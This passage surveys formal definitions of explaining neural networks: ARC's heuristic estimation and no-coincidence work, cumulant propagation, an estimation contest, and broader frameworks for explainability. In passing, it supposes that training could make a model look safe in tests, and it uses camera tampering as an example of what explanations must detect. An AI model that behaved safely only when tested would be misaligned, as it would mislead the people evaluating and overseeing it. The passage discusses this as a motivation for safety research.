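The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC has worked out what five of them do. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, or 0 if they were all negative. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. After 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, for example, these neurons would hold about 0.8 and 0.4. A third holds the amount by which the maximum so far exceeds the latest number, and the other two use the maximum of the numbers with one earlier number left out. Such features are useful because leaving out the largest number makes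 the second largest the maximum. ARC built a network by hand that uses only features of this kind, with 22 neurons, and it was right 99% of the time.

This doesn't explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. The other 11 neurons mostly have many strong connections, so ARC can't study them in small groups. Most neurons in the trained network have no known counterpart in the handmade one. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the network's accuracy from its structure at least as efficiently as by sampling.

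Networks with random weights are easier. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that is more efficient than sampling when the layers are wide. Before training, there is no learned structure to overlook, so presuming independence is relatively safe. The approach still fails on the trained network with 432 parameters, even though that network is tiny by comparison.

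### Objections to counting surprise

The number of bits depends on what else we think could have happened. Suppose the target is that the original door's eight outputs match its table, which has a surprise of 8 bits without an explanation. If we take the wiring for granted and each of the two gates could have been an AND or an OR, it takes 2 bits to state which gates they are, and nothing remains to explain. If each of the four connections into the gates could also have had a NOT, we need 4 more bits to state that none does. If each gate could have been any of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, we need 4 bits for each gate, or 8 in total, so the same explanation seems to save no bits.

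ARC doesn't address this objection directly, but its account of how it built the circuit answers it for that circuit. ARC chose between AND and OR, and between a NOT and no NOT, so counting one bit for each choice is right. With a trained network, the natural alternatives are presumably the networks that training could have selected instead. ARC says only that the bits of optimisation can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights. It didn't measure the optimisation for the ten-parameter network, so the match with 40 bits is plausible but not established. People can still use the count to compare explanations of one network if they all use the same set of alternatives, as with the four explanations of the circuit.

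A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues consider the sum of three unknown numbers, each of which is 1 or −1. The default estimate for the sum is 0. If somebody proves that the first number is 1, the estimate should rise to 1, but if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1. A person could therefore deliberately mislead the estimator by choosing which true facts to point out. Christiano and colleagues accept this and don't think any estimator could avoid it entirely. This problem matters for safety because a company could report only the structure that makes its model look reliable.

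As with description length, an explanation can score well even if people can't follow it, and an explanation of a large network might have millions of parameters. ARC accepts this too, and writes that its approach is perhaps not "interpretability". It aims to estimate quantities such as the probability of a rare and dangerous output, and a computer can use an explanation to do that even if nobody has read it.

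## How a definition turns explaining into a search problem

If only a computer has to use an explanation, a computer could also search for it. The search needs a test for whether a candidate is a correct explanation, or a score that shows which of two candidates is better. A definition can provide both. For example, a simple algorithm finds a sufficient reason by deleting features one at a time, using a verifier each time to check whether the remaining features are still sufficient.

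The definitions covered so far give a search very different things to work with.

| Kind of explanation | Objective | Checker | Known difficulty for neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| sufficient reason | few features | a verifier that covers all allowed inputs | checking is coNP-complete; finding the smallest is Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Shapley values | none, because a formula fixes the scores | recalculation | the formula covers 2ⁿ sets of n features, so tools usually approximate it |
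| circuit | few components | test runs or a verifier | many versions are intractable; quasi-minimal circuits are easier |
| causal abstraction | high interchange intervention accuracy | interventions on pairs of inputs | too easy if the map is unrestricted, since almost any algorithm fits |
| short description | few bits in total | decoding and comparison with the data | no program can always find the shortest |
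| compact proof | a high guaranteed accuracy from a short proof | a proof checker | deep networks may have no short proof with a tight bound |
| heuristic estimate | low error for a given amount of computation | comparison with a very large sample | open for trained networks |

A well-posed problem, where a program can tell which candidates are better, can still be intractable. For example, a computer can quickly check any proposed rule for the larger door, but there are far too many rules to try them all. A search will also optimise a flawed objective, as when a reward for sparsity produces features with unexplained gaps.

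### Are explanations smaller than models?

In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Paul Christiano argues that once we have a formal definition of explanation and a verifier, finding explanations is a search problem with an objective that is easy to compute. We could then try searching for explanations with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small changes.

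Christiano's example is a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. It might predict that a person will stand in front of the camera, or that somebody will tamper with the camera to make it show a picture of a face. An explanation has to be specific enough to distinguish these cases, but people don't have to be able to understand it. Christiano therefore considers finding such explanations a relatively unambitious goal for interpretability, since researchers in the field usually want explanations that people can understand.

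The search would be feasible if explanations were smaller than the models they explain. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters, so we might hope to explain one of its behaviours, such as a correlation between the words "happy" and "smile", with no more than that. Smaller explanations would be easier to find. If people searched by trying random strings of bits, they would need about a million tries to find a particular 20-bit model, but only about 33,000 to find a particular 15-bit explanation of it.

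Real training changes a model gradually, so the explanation has to be updated along with it. In a local search, a program tries small random changes to the model and keeps those that improve it. Each change to the model must then require an equal or smaller change to the explanation. Gradient descent is harder to analyse, but Christiano thinks that if the argument works for local search, it would very plausibly extend to gradient descent.

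### A pattern longer than the rules

The Game of Life shows that an explanation can be larger than the rules of the system it explains. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. Christiano estimates that these rules take perhaps 200 bits. But the only explanation of some correlation between cells might be the behaviour of one particular pattern of 250 cells, which takes 250 bits to state. Finding that pattern by random guessing would take 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as many tries as finding the rules. Other patterns could be larger, and their size has no limit.

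Christiano repairs the argument by counting the computation needed both to find the model and to run it. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and it could make two distant cells come alive one after the other. When the grid starts in a random state, gliders can cause a large correlation only if they often form by chance.

Suppose a glider forms in one of every million patches of the grid. A simulation of ten million patches will contain about ten gliders, and someone who searches ten million random patches for an explanation will also come across about ten. The search therefore takes no more computation than running the model, even though a complete description of the glider and its effects might be longer than the rules.

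This leaves the conjecture that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. Christiano finds it plausible because he knows of no clear counterexample, but he has no strong argument for it. He suggests working first on the related conjecture that we can efficiently find a program that distinguishes good actions from ones that tamper with the camera. If that is false, we couldn't train a tampering detector even with perfectly labelled examples.

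Christiano argues that reducing part of the problem to a well-posed search is progress even if the search turns out to be intractable, because people have had trouble even defining what they want from AI systems. This would be a fair reply to a sceptic who says he has just moved all the difficulty into the search, but it depends on completing the definition, which is still unfinished.

The objective must also suit what the model has learned. A language model that follows "Barack" with "Obama" has memorised a fact, and nothing inside the network explains why the fact is true. The model might also have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. Deriving both from gravity would make a more unified explanation, so a search that rewards unification might use far more computation to work out physics than it took to train the model. To prevent this, the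 objective would have to reward only the connections that the model itself uses, and it is unclear how to specify that.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

A search can succeed only if there is an explanation to find. Researchers at ARC believe that whenever a network does something extremely unlikely according to a good heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason. They call this the no-coincidence principle. In 2025, ARC's Eric Neyman proposed a precise version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture.

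A reversible circuit never gives the same output for two different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence for a random circuit. If n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of its inputs, the chance of finding none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

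The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a circuit C and an advice string π and either accepts or rejects them. V must meet two conditions.

- For every circuit with property P, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice π therefore has to identify something unusual about the circuit, but it doesn't have to prove that the circuit has property P. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, each π that it accepted would be a short proof that the circuit has P. Such proofs would exist for every circuit with the property only if NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The 99% condition lets V accept heuristic arguments, which may be wrong about a small share of circuits.

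If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, because every circuit with property P then has a short proof that it has the property. A disproof of the conjecture would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP, and so that P ≠ NP. Whether P = NP is a famous open problem, so researchers are unlikely to disprove the conjecture soon. For now, they can only look for cases that make it more or less plausible.

In 2025, John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed a version of the conjecture that replaces reversible circuits with wide neural networks with random weights. This version requires a random network's outputs on different inputs to be nearly independent, or the coincidence might not be very unlikely. They showed that the outputs are nearly independent when the activation function, the nonlinear rule each unit applies, averages zero over a bell curve of inputs. This holds, for example, for a function that is symmetric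 around zero, but not for ordinary ReLU. Using neural networks brings the conjecture closer to the systems people want to explain, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

The Hadamard conjecture is a possible counterexample to the informal principle. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by 4, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Most mathematicians expect this to be true. But if we treat the pairs of rows as independent and multiply the probabilities that each pair agrees in exactly half of its places, we would expect no such grids at large sizes. Nobody has found a simple argument that corrects this estimate for every size. A defender of the principle has to say that the conjecture is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

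Even if the computational conjecture is true, it guarantees only that the advice exists. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program does. Whoever scrambled it could easily give V the original program and the scrambling steps, but finding them by a search starting from the scrambled code would be infeasible. A 2026 overview of ARC's research concludes that the search has to follow the training process and record each structure as it forms in the weights.

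### Setting out to beat random sampling

ARC had already proposed surprise accounting as a way to score heuristic explanations. In 2025 it adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that the researchers previously had no benchmark for deciding whether an estimate was good enough.

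Sampling is a demanding benchmark because it works for networks of any structure. If we run a network on N random inputs and average its outputs, the mean squared error is the variance of a single output divided by N. The original door, for example, has an average output of 3/8 and a variance of 15/64, so a hundred random visitors give a typical error of about 0.05, and ten thousand give about 0.005.

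Sampling is very inefficient for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see it once. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities for dangerous behaviour by AI models, and then train the models to reduce them.

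### The matching sampling principle

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture M, there should be an estimator G that works for any weights θ, provided that it receives a suitable advice string π. The advice must be short, which means no longer than some fixed multiple of the number of weights. For every tolerance ε, the estimator must then do three things:

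1. finish in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times;
2. have a mean squared error no larger than ε² times the variance of the network's output, as sampling would;
3. be mechanistic, which means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

This version has a loophole, because π could simply state the network's average output. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. Somebody fixes the advice first and then picks c at random, and G has to estimate the average over x for that context. The requirement on the error becomes

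average over c of [G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² × average over c of [variance over x of M(c, x)]

For the larger door, c could be the card and nine other credentials, and x the remaining ten. Advice that listed the answer for each possible context would need 1,024 entries, but the door's rule takes only 119 bits and determines the answer in every context. For example, if c contains only a card, the door opens unless all ten remaining credentials are absent, so the average is 1 − 1/1,024.

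The third requirement still has no formal definition. ARC's overview offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that behaviour we haven't seen resembles behaviour we have seen. Its example is a function that is 1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Suppose we want the function's average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, and we check 1,000 of them and get 1 for 520 and −1 for 480. Sampling estimates the average as (520 − 480)/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the remaining values cancel out, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

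The mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong if the remaining values don't cancel out. ARC claims that there would then be a structural reason, which the advice could include. The estimator can pick the 1,000 numbers at random and still be mechanistic, because it uses randomness only to choose what to check.

Sometimes an estimator can do only slightly better than sampling, even with good advice. Suppose a circuit has 100 inputs but its output depends on only ten of them, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The advice can identify the ten inputs, but it can't explain the 49%, which is a coincidence. An estimator with time for 1,024 runs can check every combination and get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it has to treat the other half as evenly split, and its error is about as large as sampling's. ARC expects an estimator that can match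 sampling even in such cases to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

The advice is useful only if it can be found. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, an explaining algorithm observes the whole training process and produces the advice π in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. This is close to Christiano's conjecture about search, but with a numerical standard for success.

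The estimator also doesn't have to verify the advice, unlike the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture. ARC considers this acceptable because the explaining algorithm is part of the system whose accuracy the researchers would prove. For example, a training process might try many networks and keep one whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm can detect and report this, but may have no short proof of it. This approach depends on observing the training, so it would exclude a network that somebody else had trained in secret.

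### Cumulant propagation

After meeting its new standard on a simpler geometric problem, ARC turned to networks with random weights. In May 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* described a method called cumulant propagation for multilayer perceptrons. The method estimates the average of each output over random inputs for a particular set of weights. Each input is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1.

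Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The higher-order ones are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K without running the network on any input.

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
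2. For each layer, use the weights to calculate the cumulants of the units' weighted sums.
3. Approximate the activation function by a polynomial that fits well where each sum usually falls, and use it to estimate the cumulants of the units' outputs. Drop terms that are too small to matter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer, then return the estimated means.

A small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ illustrates the case K = 2. Its hidden units are u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its output is ReLU(u − v). x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 0. Applying ReLU to a Gaussian with this mean and variance gives a distribution with mean 0.56 and variance 0.68, so u − v has mean 0 and variance 1.36. Treating u − v as Gaussian gives an average output of about 0.47.

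The true average is about 0.40. The estimate is too high because u − v isn't Gaussian. For example, it is exactly 0 for the quarter of inputs where both units are off. In a wide network, each sum combines hundreds of units and is usually much closer to a Gaussian. Tracking higher-order cumulants accounts for more of the remaining difference.

The first of two adjustments that turned out to be essential concerns the terms dropped in step 3. The covariance of two units after the activation function is a sum of terms in the first, second and higher powers of their covariance before it. For two different units, the earlier covariance is usually around 1/√n, where n is the width of the network. With 256 units per layer, this is about 0.06, so its higher powers are tiny. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink in a wider network, so dropping the higher powers leaves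 a large error. The algorithm therefore handles repeated units separately. For example, when K = 2, it calculates each variance exactly from the averages of the activation function and its square.

The second adjustment applies when K is odd. The algorithm then also tracks one number that summarises the next order of cumulants. When K = 1, this number is the sum of the variances of all the units in a layer.

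With both adjustments, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network gets wider. Without them, the error stopped falling with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. Storing the cumulants more compactly also makes the algorithm about n times faster when K is at least 3.

### How it compares with sampling

For a fixed number of layers, sampling needs computation proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The compact version of cumulant propagation needs computation proportional to n/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/n². The researchers proved this for polynomial activation functions and expect the proof could extend to others.

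They also tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using about 17 billion samples per network to estimate the true averages. The compact versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of between 10 and 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the compact versions did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

Cumulant propagation was particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. The researchers replaced the last activation function with a threshold that the network seldom crossed, and compared methods that used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Sampling is nearly useless for events much rarer than 1 in 5,695, because the samples usually don't include any. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that.

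These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms are often slower than sampling, which the researchers attribute to unoptimised code. Depth is a more basic problem. The researchers conjecture that their error grows in proportion to the number of layers raised to the power K, while sampling's error doesn't grow with depth. The method also does badly on narrow networks, where including higher-order cumulants can make the estimate worse.

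ARC introduced the basic idea of cumulant propagation in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the researchers discovered the essential details only because they had reoriented their work around beating sampling. Nobody can check what they would have found otherwise, but the claim is plausible, because the version without the adjustments also looks like a sensible deduction from the weights. Comparing it with sampling shows that it isn't good enough, and analyzing its error shows which terms are missing.

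### Products of random functions

The new goal also led ARC to methods for problems outside neural networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers functions of the form

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)

where c₁ to cₖ are random and the task is to estimate the average over x. For example, each factor could be 1 if x satisfies a random condition on three of its bits and 0 otherwise. The average is then the share of all x that satisfy every condition.

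Multiplying out the whole product would usually take far too long, so the estimator multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step. Each simplification can use how the remaining factors were chosen, though not their exact contributions, to keep the information most likely to affect the final average. ARC calls these two steps "deduction" and "projection", and cumulant propagation follows roughly the same pattern.

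Up to logarithmic factors, the method roughly matches or beats sampling for random conditions on three bits and for the share of directions that lie on the chosen side of k random planes, the geometric problem that ARC solved first. It is further behind sampling for the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s, the number of ways to choose a 1 from every row without using any column twice. None of these problems needs an advice string, because their parameters are random and have no learned structure to point out.

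### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

A numerical goal also lets outsiders join the search. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to estimate the average outputs of random ReLU networks as accurately as possible with limited computation. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, and may have language models write their code. ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

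The contest hasn't supported this expectation so far. The networks in Phase 1 were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one contestant's entry and reports a contest score 4.2 times better than a sampling baseline's. The entry ran every network on the same carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones, but it still inferred the average from the resulting outputs, so it wasn't mechanistic in ARC's sense.

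The organisers made the networks in Phase 2 wider and shallower, with 1,024 units per layer and 16 layers, to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 is open until 17 October 2026 and has $100,000 in prizes. The change is reasonable if the aim is to improve mechanistic methods, but a win for one of them won't show that such methods can handle the deeper networks in Phase 1. The Phase 1 results show only what contestants managed in a few weeks, so they don't refute a claim about the best possible algorithm.

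A program can check only part of ARC's goal, because the contest's score measures error and computation but not whether a method is mechanistic. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC therefore awards separate prizes at its discretion for methods that improve understanding, and it is less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling. ARC also warned at the start that contestants could cheat the program that counts operations to measure computation, and the rules for Phase 2 ban any computation that the program doesn't count.

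### From random networks to trained ones

Training makes some higher-order cumulants much more important, and cumulant propagation may drop them. ARC hopes that an advice string could list the ones to track, and that an algorithm could update the list after every training step. The researchers compare this plan to a proof by induction. Their method for random networks is part of the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The updating algorithm would be the inductive step.

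ARC has made some progress with networks that have one very wide hidden layer and train only the weights after it. It found that the advice string has enough room for the numbers that describe the trained function, and believes an algorithm could learn them during training. Estimating the network's average output from these numbers requires summing an infinite series. ARC could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but in 2025 it was still looking for an efficient method for less extreme networks.

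The advice could also be a compressed description of the weights. Trained weights look unusual compared with independent random numbers, but they might look typical of some more structured distribution. If the advice described that distribution, the estimator could again treat the network as a random draw from it. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated, because a network might, for example, first scramble its weights and then use the scrambled values. The estimator would then need a short description of those values instead.

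In a small experiment in the May 2026 paper, the researchers trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16. They used cumulant propagation to estimate how far the smaller network was from imitating the larger one, and trained it to reduce that estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network moved away from its random starting point.

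Real data pose another problem, because nobody has a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC's overview proposes learning the distribution of inputs from samples while still analysing the model mechanistically. The reasoning is that training might have shaped the model to look safe in tests, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data to deceive people studying the model. ARC has spent little time on this part of the plan.

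The search still has no working example for trained networks in general. The same overview says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which advice about structure corrects an estimate. It also says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag.

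## Whether one definition can cover every kind of explanation

Each definition covers only one kind of explanation. A search for sufficient reasons will never return a circuit, for example, and a loan applicant can't learn why she was refused from a proof of the network's accuracy. This makes it hard to say whether a given circuit is better than a given heat map, so several researchers have proposed a single definition for all kinds. But a definition broad enough to include everything people call an explanation might not exclude anything, and then researchers couldn't use it to guide a search or settle a disagreement.

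### Explanations as functions, sentences and matching steps

Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019), in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, define an explanation as the result of a function g that combines an input x with the model's output f(x). The result could be a photograph with the recognised object highlighted, or a sentence about it. They call g valid if someone who sees only the explanation can work out the output, so that for some function t

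t(g(x, f(x))) ≈ f(x)

on average. They call g complete if nobody can predict the output from the information in the input that is unrelated to the explanation. They prove that for yes-or-no outputs, under mild conditions, every valid g is also complete.

The simplest function that passes both tests repeats the output, since "the door opened" lets anyone recover the output exactly. Wolf and colleagues clearly don't want this, because in their example of a broccoli picture they count "it is green, has a flowering head" as the explanation and "this is an image of a broccoli" as the label. Their consistency property would help, because it requires inputs with similar explanations to put the model in similar internal states. Repeating the output would give visitors at (0,0,0) and (1,0,0) the same explanation, "the door stayed shut", although the copy of a is 0 for one and 1 for the other. But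 consistency is optional in their framework. They also leave out whether people can understand an explanation, because they don't think anyone can formalise that.

In *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023) use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, to describe an explainer as a process that takes an input and parameters and returns an output and an explanation. They define the explanation using an institution, a general description of a formal language. An institution consists of vocabularies, the sentences each vocabulary allows, and the situations that would make those sentences true. An explanation is then either a set of sentences (syntactic) or an interpretation that gives them meaning (semantic).

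Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a classifier of flying objects. "If it flies and isn't an animal, it is a plane" is a syntactic explanation, and the truth table of that sentence is a semantic one. For Grad-CAM, the formal language has a name for each pixel and one predicate, "is salient". A list of salient pixels is a sentence in this language, and the coloured heat map is its interpretation. LIME's bar charts have the same structure, with features instead of pixels. They conclude that the two methods have the same expressive power if they have equally many pixels and features. A user study of which method people prefer therefore compares two ways of drawing an explanation.

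This is a useful result, but the definition specifies only a class of candidate explanations. It excludes systems that return no explanation, and it doesn't require the sentences to be true of the model. "A code always opens the door" counts because it is well formed, even though it is false for a visitor who has only a code. The paper treats this breadth as a strength because the definition covers several earlier informal ones. The paper also claims to give the first formal definition of "explanation", which overlooks Wolf and colleagues and the logicians who had defined sufficient reasons.

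*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) presents a similarly broad framework but claims less for it. It describes attributions, counterfactuals, rules and explanations written by language models in terms of the same five roles: interpreting the data, interpreting the model, interpreting the output, an optional later analysis, and combining the results. Zhong states that fitting a method into the framework doesn't establish that the method's explanations are faithful or that anybody understands them. The framework is mainly for keeping records that let an auditor trace each claim back to its evidence.

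A general definition can exclude more than this. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) compares two systems, such as a network and a person. The network is interpretable by the person on a given input if each of its intermediate results is within a distance δ of one of the person's, in the same order. Suppose a guard checks the card with the code, then the card with the fingerprint. At (1,1,1), both of the guard's checks give 1, and so does the unit h in the door network. At (0,1,1), both checks give 0 but h is 1, so the match fails for any δ below 1. The definition therefore rules out an account that gets every answer right by the wrong steps. Someone still has to choose δ, and it is unclear how to measure the intermediate results in a guard's head.

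### Explaining every part and how the parts combine

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and a purpose. It also provides a test for whether a model is inherently explainable. The test treats the model as a graph of operations.

1. Divide the graph into parts. For each part, state a hypothesis about what it does and give evidence that the hypothesis is true.
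2. Do the same for each way in which the parts combine.
3. Continue until one hypothesis covers the whole model, from its inputs to its outputs.

The evidence can be a mathematical derivation or an experiment, as long as the audience accepts the method. The hypothesis can be much simpler than the evidence. For example, a patient who can't assess the clinical trials can still understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart.

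The hypotheses for the door are that h encodes whether there is a second credential, that the other hidden unit copies the card, and that the output unit opens the door when both hidden units are 1. The evidence for each hypothesis is the truth table of the unit it describes.

The test excludes attributions on their own, because a list of scores can only be evidence for a hypothesis about what a part of the model does and doesn't contain one. Many practitioners would object, since attribution is the most popular class of explanation among those Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. The table compares this test with two of the broader definitions.

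| Account of the door | Can someone recover the output from it alone? | Is it a set of sentences or an interpretation of one? | Does it explain every part with evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the door opened" or "the door stayed shut" | yes | yes | no |
| "a code always opens the door" | no | yes | no |
| each visitor's Shapley values, with absent inputs set to 0 | yes, because they add up to the output | yes | no |
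| what each unit does, and how the units combine | no | yes | yes |

The last account fails the first test because it is the same for every visitor, so nobody could tell from it alone whether the door had opened. Adding the visitor's credentials would fix this.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* applies its test to several kinds of model. A linear regression with five features passes, because each feature contributes its coefficient per unit and the contributions add up. With 10,000 features, each coefficient is still easy to explain, but most people learn nothing useful from being told that all 10,000 contributions add up. The larger model might pass if its features fell into meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medications. Decision trees pass because each path is a rule and exactly one path applies to any input.

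The most realistic case is PREDICT, a statistical model that estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. About a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use it. The explanation has 12 hypotheses about single predictors (for example, each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%), four about groups of predictors, and one about the whole model. The researchers drafted it with generative AI and checked it by hand against the original publications.

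Their argument that dense neural networks fail is weaker. Their example network, with four inputs, two layers of 16 neurons and one output, has 336 connections and so 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible subgraphs, which is too many to search. But a large number of candidates doesn't make a good one hard to find. The deletion algorithm finds a sufficient reason without trying every subset of the features, and Yip and colleagues worked out how a layer of 512 neurons does its job without trying every subgraph. The paper also concludes that most dense networks aren't explainable, but it describes its test as sufficient but not necessary, so failing the test can't show that a network is unexplainable.

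A deeper difficulty is that a program can check whether an explanation covers every part of the model, but it takes an audience to reject useless explanations. For the regression with 10,000 features, the paper accepts that "all 10,000 contributions add up" is formally valid and explains how all the parts combine. This explanation fails only because the audience learns nothing from it. A description of every neuron's weighted sum, followed by "each layer feeds the next", would fail for the same reason.

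### Interpretability as symmetry

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, January 2026) defines which models are interpretable, rather than which statements explain a model. It proposes four conditions, called symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation. The definition is relative to a user's "mental models", the set of functions that the user can reason about.

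- Inference equivariance means that the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and then predicting must give the same answer as running the model and translating its output.
- Information invariance means that the model can replace its input with a much smaller summary without losing anything relevant to the output. For the larger door, the summary could be whether there is a card and whether there is any other credential. This reduces 1,048,576 combinations to four.
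- Concept-closure invariance means that the model's concepts apply to the same things as the user's. Translating "black" into French as "noir" passes, but translating it as "un" doesn't.
- Structural invariance means that the model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

The second condition is there partly to make the first one checkable. Even for black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels, checking every prediction would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs. (The paper says this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It is actually about 10³⁰, which is far fewer, but still hopeless.)

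Barbiero and colleagues show that the fourth condition depends on the user by comparing a student who can reason only about weighted sums with a researcher who can also handle a sum that changes slope. A model that computes XOR is interpretable for the researcher but not for the student. The original door is interpretable for both, because we can give the card two points and each other credential one, and open the door at three. If the door instead required a card and exactly one other credential, no points system would work, so the student could not understand the rule.

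Each condition also suggests ways to build models. Selecting a few features helps with information invariance. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts in the user's vocabulary and then use them to predict the output, satisfy concept-closure invariance. Restricting a model to linear or monotone functions satisfies structural invariance for users who think in those terms. But the definition excludes a lot that practitioners accept. It disqualifies SHAP and LIME because they work with the original inputs, decision trees when their inputs are pixels, and sparse autoencoders because they have no well-defined structure.

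In June 2026, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice et al.) reduced the list to three conditions and gave each a penalty that a program can calculate.

| Condition | Example | What the penalty measures |
|---|---|---|
| the model's concept scores rise when the user's do | enlarging an apple should raise "size" | score changes in the wrong direction |
| the output changes only when a concept changes | turning an apple upside down leaves "round" the same, so it shouldn't change the output | how much of the output's gradient lies outside the directions that change the concepts |
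| the output is a function of the concepts that the user can handle | a linear function at any point equals the average of its values at equal distances on either side | departures from that class, such as a non-zero second derivative |

Developers can add these penalties to the training loss, but this enforces the conditions only approximately and only on the training distribution. They can also build the conditions into the architecture, which guarantees them for every input.

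The penalties make some claims about existing models testable. Barbiero and colleagues asked the language model Qwen2.5 to answer questions and write out its reasoning, then used the second penalty to measure how far the answer depended on that reasoning. The model scored above 0.8, where 1 is the worst possible violation. They also asked models that handle images and text which of two pictures of a digit was redder. The models often got it wrong, and two of them could change their answers when the pictures swapped places. But when the researchers used one model's internal vectors to match each picture to the nearest of a set of examples ordered by redness, the ranking was perfect, so that model had the information but failed to use it correctly when asked.

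The paper also rates LIME, SHAP, decision trees, circuits, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction as failing all three conditions by default. Circuits and causal abstractions fail because they describe part of a network's computation but leave the network free to use any other information. Someone who has to explain a network already in use can't redesign it to prevent this. The definition also gives them no way to choose between two proposed circuits, because it assesses the network rather than the explanation.

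The paper's experiments don't support its main claim, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. The researchers trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that predicted the next word from concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, an extra path for information that the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. But a model with a residual doesn't fully satisfy the definition, because its output can change when no concept changes, which the second condition forbids. In the best version, the residual can't affect how the concept path learns, but switching the residual off to leave only the part that satisfies the definition returns the perplexity to roughly that of the concepts-only model.

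Both versions of the definition also put few limits on how a network computes its concepts. Suppose a dog classifier's only concept is "husky", and its output copies that concept. The output then depends only on a concept, through the simplest possible function, and the concept may cover the same dogs that the user calls huskies. Both versions seem to allow this, although the whole computation is hidden inside the concept. The unrestricted map that made a wrong algorithm fit the door network hid the computation in the same way.

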